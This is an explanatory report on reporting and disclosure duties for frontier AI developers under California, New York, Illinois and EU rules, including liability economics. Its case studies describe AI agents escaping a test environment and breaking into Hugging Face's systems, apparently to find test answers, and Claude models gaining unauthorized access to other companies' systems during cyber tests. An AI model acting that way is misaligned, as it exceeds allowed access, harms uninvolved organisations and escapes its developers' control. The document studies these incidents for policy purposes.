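# Disclosure and reporting duties without a finding of fault in frontier AI regulation

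## What is a duty to report without a finding of fault?

Many laws require people to report information after certain events, whether or not anyone did anything wrong. Infectious disease is the most familiar case. In England, *The Health Protection (Notification) Regulations 2010* require a doctor with reasonable grounds to suspect that a patient has a notifiable disease, such as acute meningitis or polio, to notify an officer of the local authority in writing within three days. If the case is urgent, the doctor must notify the officer orally as soon as practicable. The doctor gives the patient's name, address and date of birth, the date the symptoms began and, where relevant, the patient's job and recent travel. The notification does not cover how careful the patient or the doctor was. A second doctor need not notify if they reasonably believe that a colleague already has, an exception that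 makes sense only if the aim is to inform the officer.

California's rules are much the same. The California Department of Public Health's *Reportable Diseases and Conditions* sorts illnesses by how urgently health care providers must report them. Providers must telephone immediately about measles or anthrax, report malaria within one working day, and report Lyme disease within seven days. They must also report any unusual disease immediately, even if it isn't listed.

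Since 2025, several American states have applied this pattern to the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Unlike a doctor, who reports on somebody else's illness and has little to fear from the report, an AI company reports on its own product and may later end up in court over the same event.

### Frontier models and the two kinds of duty

A frontier model is, roughly, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53, sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training and any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or started to. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. SB 53 took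 effect at the start of 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. There is no general federal counterpart, according to Merken and Scarcella's Reuters article *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026).

These laws contain disclosure duties, which require developers to publish information, and reporting duties, which require them to send information to a public authority. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which is its own account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must publish a report alongside each new model. A developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that telling the state is different from telling the public,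 and SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law.

The idea is slightly older than the statutes. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report near misses as well as actual harms. Near misses have no victim and often no wrongdoer, so a reporting system that required one or the other would miss many of them.

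### Fault, liability and penalties

Fault is careless, reckless or intentionally harmful conduct that falls below a legal standard. Negligence, the careless kind of fault, is a failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. Liability is legal responsibility for harm. Courts normally enforce it by ordering the responsible party to pay compensation. Strict liability is liability that does not depend on fault.

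Suppose oil leaks from a company's storage pit and ruins a neighbour's well. In a negligence case, the neighbour has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by never inspecting the pit wall. Under strict liability, the neighbour only has to show that the company's oil did the damage, however good the inspections were. A civil penalty is money that a rule-breaker pays to the state without a criminal conviction, and the state can collect it even if the well is undamaged.

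Specialists sometimes blur these terms. The Future of Privacy Forum's generally careful explainer, *California's SB 53*, applied the label "strict liability" to a provision in an earlier version of New York's bill that would have banned the release of models posing an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The label is misleading because deciding whether a risk is unreasonable means weighing it against what the developer could sensibly have done, which is much closer to negligence. A proposal before the US Senate in September 2026 is more openly about fault. Merken and Scarcella describe a "duty of care" under which AI companies would have to show that they had taken precautions against harm.

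A duty to report falls outside these categories because it requires the company to provide information whether or not the company also owes anyone money.

### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who describes a duty as applying "without a finding of fault" may mean any of the following:

- The trigger does not mention fault. The duty arises from an event, a date or the size of a company, and nobody has to judge anyone's conduct first.
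- Filing concedes no fault. A company that reports remains free to deny that it did anything wrong, or that its product caused the harm.
- The report cannot serve as proof of fault. A court or agency that wants to establish carelessness has to do so with other evidence.

People tend to confuse a reporting duty that doesn't depend on fault with a rule that a report is not an admission of fault, but a company's lawyers have good reason to distinguish them. A legislature can write a reporting trigger that doesn't mention fault without adding such a rule, as California's did.

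The duties in SB 53 arise from a company's size, the release of a model, the calendar, and a list of events. In short, the listed events are a break-in or theft involving a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model's use of deception against its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The last event concerns deception by the model, not by the developer. The act also defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one. Foreseeability is a standard ingredient of negligence, but here it describes the risk, and a developer cannot escape the duty to report by showing that it took every sensible precaution. The Legislature found that collective safety will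 depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it did not write a general duty of care into the act.

Conduct that is or looks blameworthy can also fail to trigger a duty to report. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubted that any of the state laws required OpenAI to report this. Three of the four listed kinds of incident require actual harm at least as serious as bodily injury, and the fourth, deception by the model, depends on several contested conditions at once. A deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco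 news site. California's Attorney General has nonetheless announced an investigation. The state is therefore looking into possible blame for an incident that apparently did not have to be reported, which is the reverse of the doctor's case.

Reporting laws usually need an explicit sentence, known as a non-admission clause, to establish that filing a report concedes no fault. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 803.16* (2013), a medical device maker's report to the Food and Drug Administration "is not necessarily an admission" that the device, the company or its employees caused or contributed to the event, and the company may deny that they did. Congress has enacted a broader version, the U.S. Code's *Safety report disclaimers*, which also covers food, drugs, cosmetics and dietary supplements. The word "necessarily" protects the act of filing, but it seems to give much less protection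 to a manufacturer that writes in the report that its valve was defective.

SB 53 has no non-admission clause, but a developer does not confess to negligence merely by filing a report. It must explain why the incident qualifies, which may mean stating in writing that it lost control of a model and that somebody was hurt as a result. This comes close to conceding causation but leaves open whether the developer was careless. Nothing in the act settles how a court should treat such a statement.

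A non-admission clause also would not stop someone from using a report to build an accusation. In its technical report on the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI wrote that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). That statement admits no breach of a legal duty, but a lawyer trying to prove negligence would still find it useful, since such cases often depend on what a company knew and when. OpenAI published this account by choice, and it is far more detailed than anything SB 53 requires. The state's incident form asks only for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally, so a developer could complete it without mentioning warning signs.

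The remaining claim, that the report cannot serve as proof, holds only if there is a use limit, which is a rule restricting how courts or agencies may use a report against the person who filed it. Use limits are often partial, and an oil spill in Oklahoma shows how much protection a partial one gives.

In March 1975 oil escaped from a retention pit at a drilling site near Enid and reached Boggie Creek, a tributary of the Arkansas River system. The operator, L. O. Ward, notified the Environmental Protection Agency, as federal water pollution law required. A fuller written report followed and was passed to the Coast Guard, which assessed a civil penalty of $500. Ward objected that the government had forced him to incriminate himself. The statute's use limit kept the notification, and anything learned by exploiting it, out of criminal cases other than those for perjury or false statements, but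 it did not cover civil penalties. In *United States v. Ward* (1980) the U.S. Supreme Court held that the penalty was civil, so the constitutional protection against self-incrimination did not apply. Ward had to pay, but the trial court had already reduced the penalty to $250, partly because it believed he had been diligent in cleaning up.

Nobody had to find Ward careless, because the duty to report and the penalty both arose from the discharge. The statute made it a violation to discharge oil in harmful quantities, so a person could break the law without being at fault and still have to report the discharge to the government. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought this went too far. He would have barred the government from using an operator's own report to assess the penalty, but would have let it use the report to recover the cost of the cleanup. His view did not prevail, and the case shows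 that a report required without a finding of fault can still have consequences.

SB 53 does not limit how a report can be used, even in criminal cases. It provides that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", so an injured person keeps any claim they already had. Its exemption of incident reports from the public records law makes them harder for outsiders to obtain, but does not prohibit anyone who lawfully has a report from relying on it. The act also lets the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services pass incident reports to other state agencies and the federal government.

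### Breaking the duty

Someone can still be found at fault later for failing to report or for reporting falsely. Either is a violation in itself, separate from whatever the report was supposed to cover.

The oil statute of 1975 punished failure to report a spill more heavily than the spill itself. The civil penalty for a discharge could not exceed $5,000, while a person who failed to notify the government of one faced a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Failing to report disease can also be punished. In California, failing to report a listed communicable disease is a misdemeanor, and failing to report an illness caused by pesticides carries a civil penalty of $250. In England, a laboratory must notify the public health agency within seven days of identifying a listed disease agent in a human sample. Under *The Health Protection (Notification) Regulations 2010*, its operator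 commits an offence by failing to do so "without reasonable excuse". The duty arises from what is in the sample, but conduct matters to a conviction because the court has to consider why the laboratory did not report.

SB 53 makes a large frontier developer liable to a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them. Missing the 15-day reporting deadline is a violation even if the developer has a reasonable excuse, though the reason might well affect how severe the violation looks. By contrast, the act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This is effectively a fault test, because a developer that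 was honestly wrong after taking proper care has not broken the rule. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists this exception among the amendments that softened the bill, along with a reduction of the maximum penalty from $10 million.

A large developer can also incur the penalty by failing to follow the frontier AI framework it wrote for itself. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI in September 2026 of at least three violations of SB 53 that year. OpenAI's framework, published in May, commits it to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra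 without publishing any tiers. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and pointed to the evaluations it had published under a separate internal framework.

These are allegations from an outside group, and only a court can impose the penalty. To win, the Attorney General would need to prove that OpenAI failed to do what it had promised, but not that any of the three models hurt anyone or was even unsafe to release.

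## What must frontier AI developers disclose, and what triggers each duty?

New York and Illinois reused SB 53's computing threshold, its revenue threshold and, almost word for word, its list of critical safety incidents, so a developer that falls under one of the three laws will usually fall under all of them. The European Union wrote its rules separately, with a lower computing threshold, a different definition of an incident and much larger fines.

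### The state laws

An earlier, tougher version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act defined a large developer by computing power and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to another law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue, as in California. The maximum penalties are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

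New York kept some requirements of its own. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also register with the state, name their main owners and pay a share of the scheme's running costs. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, but this barely limits its coverage of models that anyone can use over the internet. The act exempts accredited universities in the state when they are doing academic research.

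Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It is the first of the three laws to require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers have until the start of 2028 to publish a framework (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026).

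The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed law, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits audit fees that depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the framework and publication rules. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

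### The European rules

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It has no revenue test. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

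The act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is broader than the American list in that it covers serious property damage without requiring a billion-dollar loss. It is also narrower, since it doesn't obviously cover a model that deceives its developer without doing any harm.

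The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into specific steps. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused, but a company that stays out still owes the duties in Article 55 and has to show some other adequate way of meeting them. Commitment 9 of the code's safety and security chapter deals with serious incidents. It replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines that depend on the harm, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

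- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The first report can be brief. Updates are due at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

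Much less of this material reaches the public in Europe than in the United States. A signatory sends its framework and a report on each new model to the AI Office, and publishes summaries only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. In this report's terms, Europe relies mainly on reporting duties, while US states combine reporting with disclosure.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois | EU (Article 55 and code) |
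|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| **What they publish** | Framework (large developers); report with each new model | Same | Same, plus audit summary and redacted audit report | Summaries of framework and model reports, where needed |
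| **What they report** | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risk from internal use (large developers) | Same, plus registration | Same, plus registration and audit report | Serious incidents; framework and model reports; notice of crossing the threshold |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
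| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation (engrossed bill) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
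| **Start date** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

In all three states, the deadline shortens to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, which need not be the office that handles ordinary reports.

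The penalties differ by more than the table suggests. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million American penalty would be 0.01 percent of revenue, while the European maximum would be about $300 million. An American attorney general could allege several violations at once, but it would take about 300 at $1 million each to match the European maximum.

### What sets off each duty

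Most of the duties depend on a company's size and the computing power it uses. A large developer must have a published framework even in a year when it releases nothing. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change. Registration in New York and the audit in Illinois also depend on these criteria. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold, or of learning that it will.

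A company's duties can begin before its model works, because New York's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has started to train a frontier model and intends to use enough computing power. Whether the company counts as a large frontier developer depends on its revenue in the previous calendar year, so a young company that has raised billions and sold almost nothing can be a frontier developer without being a large one. It must report incidents and publish basic information about its models, but it does not need a framework, and the main penalty clauses in New York and California do not apply to it.

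Large developers must also submit summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. In California, they send these to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. New York lets a developer use a different schedule if the state agrees. This duty may be one of the more important ones because it covers models that nobody outside the company has seen.

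Other duties arise from a planned act, usually the release of a model. All three states require a report at or before the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer must report the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. It can include this information in the "system card" that leading companies already publish with their models.

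This duty applies only when a developer deploys a model. In New York, deploying means making the model available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company that keeps a powerful model for its own engineers therefore never has to publish a report on it. Because the developer chooses when to release a model, it knows in advance when the duty will apply and has little excuse for missing it.

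The remaining trigger is a critical safety incident or its European counterpart. The developer doesn't control the timing of an incident or, perhaps, the facts, and it matters a good deal when the deadline starts. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, according to the reporting section as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. New York's 72 hours run from a determination that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

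Suppose a frontier model is running machinery in a warehouse, stops responding to its developer's commands, and injures a worker. On Monday, engineers find logs that point clearly to the model, and two weeks later an internal review confirms it. New York requires the report by Thursday of the first week. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only when the review ended and had 15 days from then to report it. A court might well reject that argument, but it would be much harder to make under New York's wording.

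Because the deadline is short, a developer's first report will often be incomplete or partly wrong, so the state laws allow the developer to amend it after learning more. Members of the public can also submit reports. The receiving office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

None of these triggers requires fault. "Reasonable belief" comes closest, but it depends on what the developer knew about the incident, regardless of how careful it was beforehand. Similarly, a doctor in England must report a disease when there are reasonable grounds to suspect it. The Illinois audit ends in a judgment about the company's conduct, but the company must undergo the audit before anyone has reached that judgment.

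Fault can matter when an authority punishes a breach. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" infringed the rules. A provider that missed a deadline despite taking every sensible precaution would have broken its duty, but the Commission should not be able to fine it. The American state laws do not require intent or negligence to penalize a failure to report.

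### The proposed FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed a federal bill in July 2026 that borrows heavily from state laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the states' four kinds of critical safety incident but no longer requires death or injury for two of them, unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights and "loss of control" of a model. The items on deception and on harm from a catastrophic risk are much the same as in the state laws.

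This is probably the most important change in the bill's reporting provisions. Under the state laws, a developer that loses control of a model and regains it before anyone is hurt generally has nothing to report. Under the bill, it would have to report within 72 hours of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that this had happened. The government would then learn about near misses, as Kolt and colleagues wanted in 2024.

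The bill's list of definitions does not include loss of control. The term clearly covers a model that copies itself to an outside server, but it is less clear whether it covers an agent that keeps working for ten minutes after someone tells it to stop, or one that deletes a file it had no permission to touch. Under a broad reading, developers might have to report minor malfunctions every week, while a narrow one could let them avoid reporting fairly serious events. The injury requirement in the state laws largely separates minor malfunctions from serious events, but it excludes almost everything that ends without a casualty.

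Reports would go to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days after enactment to set up a confidential channel. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and to sue over violations. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to report it to a law enforcement agency.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day a violation continues would count as a separate violation. A developer that filed ten days late could owe about $10 million. The clause also covers every frontier developer, including those too small for the main penalties in New York. But a false statement in a model report would break the rule only if the developer made it "knowingly", and the bill keeps the exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

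The bill also changes the definition of a large developer to a company that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would cover well-funded companies whose revenue falls below the states' $500 million threshold.

Merken and Scarcella noted that Congress had not enacted any such duty by mid-September 2026. The FRONTIER Act was then one of several proposals, and developers have no duties under it unless it passes.

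California and New York allow state offices to designate federal reporting rules that are at least substantially equivalent to their own, and a developer can then meet the state reporting requirements by following the federal rules. New York would still require a copy of each report. The engrossed Illinois bill added the condition that the federal rules require comparable independent audits.

### The Hugging Face incident

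The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face is a good test of these definitions because it was serious, the companies have described it publicly, and it fits the state laws badly. According to *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards deliberately switched off. The models broke out of the test environment, apparently to find the test answers in Hugging Face's systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and another was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI said it had never meant to release.

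Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. Neither company reported any injury.

The weights item does not apply on these facts. The agents were looking for test answers, and neither company has described anyone taking or altering the weights of a frontier model. The state laws also require death or bodily injury, and neither occurred. The federal bill would drop the injury requirement but would still require that someone accessed the weights.

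The incident probably does not count as harm from a catastrophic risk, although it seems to have involved two things the definition covers: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model "evading the control" of its developer. The definition also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. On the most natural reading, such a risk materializes only when losses on that scale occur, and neither company's account describes anything close to that.

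Loss of control is the item on which the state laws and the federal bill differ. According to Hugging Face's analysis, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*, the agents were on the internet for more than four days before the attack, although OpenAI had intended them to stay inside a closed environment. It is hard to see what "loss of control" would mean if it did not cover this, though OpenAI could argue that the agents were still pursuing the task it had set and that it could have shut them down once it noticed. The incident would very probably be reportable under the FRONTIER Act, but it is not reportable under the loss-of-control item in California, New York or Illinois.

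Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) correctly states that this item in SB 53 covers loss of control that results in death or bodily injury. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary incorrectly gives the result as "injury or major property damage", which would at least arguably cover the Hugging Face case.

The deception item, which doesn't require an injury, is the hardest to apply. Breaking out of a test environment subverts the developer's controls, but it isn't necessarily deceptive. The behavior must also have occurred outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, but presumably not hacking aimed at OpenAI itself, so this exception may not help the company. Finally, the episode must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident",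 which suggests that it did, but also said the models were pursuing a narrow testing goal, which suggests that it didn't. A developer could conclude in good faith that it had no duty to report, as California's emergency office did in August.

It is unclear whether the intrusion meets the European definition. It would have to amount to serious harm to property or a breach of rules protecting fundamental rights, and a leak of personal data might lead to such a breach. When Hugging Face published its account, it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customer data. The intrusion seems to fit much better under Commitment 9's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which has a five-day reporting deadline, and a cautious signatory would probably report it. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market, so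 the prototype's part in the incident may not be covered.

Duties triggered by a model's release would not have applied to the prototype either, because OpenAI never planned to deploy it. Under the state laws, a government seems most likely to learn about a model like this from the required summaries of risk from internal use. Developers submit these summaries every few months, and they remain confidential.

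The hacking took place between July 9 and July 13, according to the Washington Examiner. If OpenAI had formed a reasonable belief on July 13 that an incident had occurred, a 72-hour report would have been due on July 16, the day Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose models were responsible. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 28. OpenAI told the public on July 21, after the first deadline but before the second. It said its security team had detected the activity internally but did not say when, and an investigator enforcing a 72-hour rule would ask for that date early on.

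Older laws do not fill the gap well. Federal securities rules require public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data, Merken and Scarcella explain. These breach laws generally place the duty on the company whose data leaked, which in this case would have been Hugging Face, the victim. The problem is not limited to OpenAI. Merken and Scarcella also note that Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

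### Putting the laws into practice

California has the only state law in force. Its Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports on the short form described earlier and, beginning in January 2027, must produce an annual anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Because the individual reports are exempt from the public records law, this summary may be how most people learn whether developers have reported anything. Few events qualify, so the summary could be very short.

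New York has had to set up an office first. The legislature placed it within the Department of Financial Services, and it is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire in September 2026, a little over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. She said then that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". The Act lets the office add reporting and publication requirements, but a kill switch requirement would govern how developers build and run their models, so it would probably need a new law.

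New York's registration portal opened on November 10, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Large developers must register by January 1, 2027, list everyone who owns 5% or more of the company if it is privately held or 50% or more if it is public, and give three contacts who can answer the state's questions. The penalty specifically for failing to register is $1,000 a day, although Chip Dispatch's headline put the fines at $1 million. The office will publish the names of registered companies, so outsiders can see which developers accept that the law applies to them.

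A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT will receive the incident reports, but only the Attorney General can sue over a missing one. The office must produce an annual report from 2028, and the engrossed Illinois bill set 2029 for the first such report in that state.

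## Why require information from a company that has done nothing wrong?

The simplest reason is that the company has facts the state lacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, which are logs of what a model wrote and did. The search missed a batch, and the company found the fourth incident, from January 2026, only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first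 pass flagged, and found no other case as serious.

Regulators could not have run that search because they did not have the transcripts. Victims are not much better placed, since they may notice an intruder without knowing whose model it is, as Hugging Face did in July. A law that required reports only after a finding of fault would also require someone to judge fault before getting the facts. Nobody can judge whether Anthropic, or the partner that built the tests, was careless without first learning what happened.

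The harm may also fall on outsiders. A customer who finds a product too risky can stop buying it, which gives the seller some reason to be open about the risks. The organizations that Claude broke into had no say in how Anthropic tested its models, whether or not they were customers. Hospital patients harmed by a cyberattack that somebody else's model carried out would have had no say in that model's testing either.

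Early warnings can help other companies too. The same partner built the tests in all four incidents, so any other developer using its tests would want to hear about the misconfiguration quickly, whoever was to blame. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues, in discussing reporting systems, that even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harmful event. If careful companies also have accidents, a system that collected reports only from careless ones would miss some of the most useful cases.

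California's law does a rather poor job of informing other developers, who may learn nothing from a confidential report until the state's annual summary.

### Evidence before rules

California first considered a law based more directly on fault. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that would have required frontier developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The Attorney General could have sued developers that failed to do so. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of how the state should govern AI.

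The result was the California report, published in June 2025, which takes no position on any particular bill. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry, including how companies acquire data, keep models secure and test them before release. They recommend a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information and other people can check it through means such as independent evaluations, legal protection for whistleblowers and reports of harmful events. They also recommend "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that a government adopts partly to learn what later rules should contain.

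*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), applies this reasoning to SB 53. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. A disclosure law lets lawmakers act early without settling much. The companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government checks what they say.

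This isn't an independent endorsement of the earlier report, because Singer was a lead writer of both and Cuéllar worked on both. Several contributors have since moved to organizations with a direct interest in the law. One author now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, Cuéllar is at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report and co-wrote the paper on SB 1047, is at OpenAI.

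The argument from evidence is a persuasive case for starting with disclosure, but it gives little reason to stop there. ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It adds that all three leading developers have retreated from or sidestepped safety promises of their own in the past two years. Checking is also limited so far, because California and New York require no independent audits and those in Illinois do not begin until 2028. Singer and colleagues themselves call SB 53 a first step and say that California will need a stronger system for evaluating models.

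### Why the threat of a lawsuit may not be enough

An obvious objection is that companies already have a reason to be careful, because people they harm can sue. The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard framework for thinking about this. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules will control a risk better:

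- **Knowledge.** If companies understand the risk better than the government does, liability has an advantage, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them.
- **Ability to pay.** A company that could not pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it, which favors regulation.
- **The chance of escaping a lawsuit.** Victims may not know who harmed them, or may be unable to prove it. This also favors regulation.
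- **Administrative costs.** Courts have work to do only when somebody sues, whereas a regulator costs money every year. This usually favors liability.

Frontier AI could cause more harm than its developer can pay for, and victims might struggle to trace the harm to a particular model. Both are reasons to regulate developers in advance instead of relying on lawsuits after harm occurs. But the developer also knows much more than the government, which is a reason to rely on liability instead.

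A hypothetical example shows why a developer's ability to pay matters. Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, and the developer could reduce that chance to 0.2% by spending $500 million. The developer has $10 billion in assets, so it cannot lose more than that in court.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of the disaster** | 1% | 0.2% | |
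| **Expected harm to everyone** | $1 billion | $200 million | $800 million |
| **Expected liability of the developer** | $100 million | $20 million | $80 million |

Society gains $800 million from a precaution that costs $500 million, so the developer should take it. But the developer saves only $80 million, so it won't take the precaution if it cares only about money. It would need at least $62.5 billion in assets to save as much as the precaution costs.

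A company has even less incentive to take precautions if it might escape a lawsuit. A precaution that costs *C* and reduces the probability of harm *H* by *d* is worth taking if *d* × *H* is greater than *C*. But a company with assets *A*, facing a probability *q* that victims will sue and win, compares *C* with *q* × *d* × (the smaller of *H* and *A*). If *q* is one half, even a company that could pay the whole $100 billion would save only $400 million in expected liability, so it would decline to spend $500 million on the precaution.

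Real developers have other reasons to be careful, including their reputations and the consciences of their staff. These may well be enough in many cases, but a legislature would be taking a chance by relying on them.

The government could order the developer to take the precaution, but it needs the figures in the table to know whether the order makes sense. Suppose the true probabilities were half as large, so that the precaution cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.1%. The benefit would then be $400 million, and the order would waste $100 million. The developer's test results, incident logs and costs are the best evidence of which case is real, and the developer has every reason to describe the less alarming one. A duty to disclose is meant to give the government this evidence. It does not assume that the developer has done anything wrong, since the government needs the figures just as much if the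 precaution turns out to be unnecessary.

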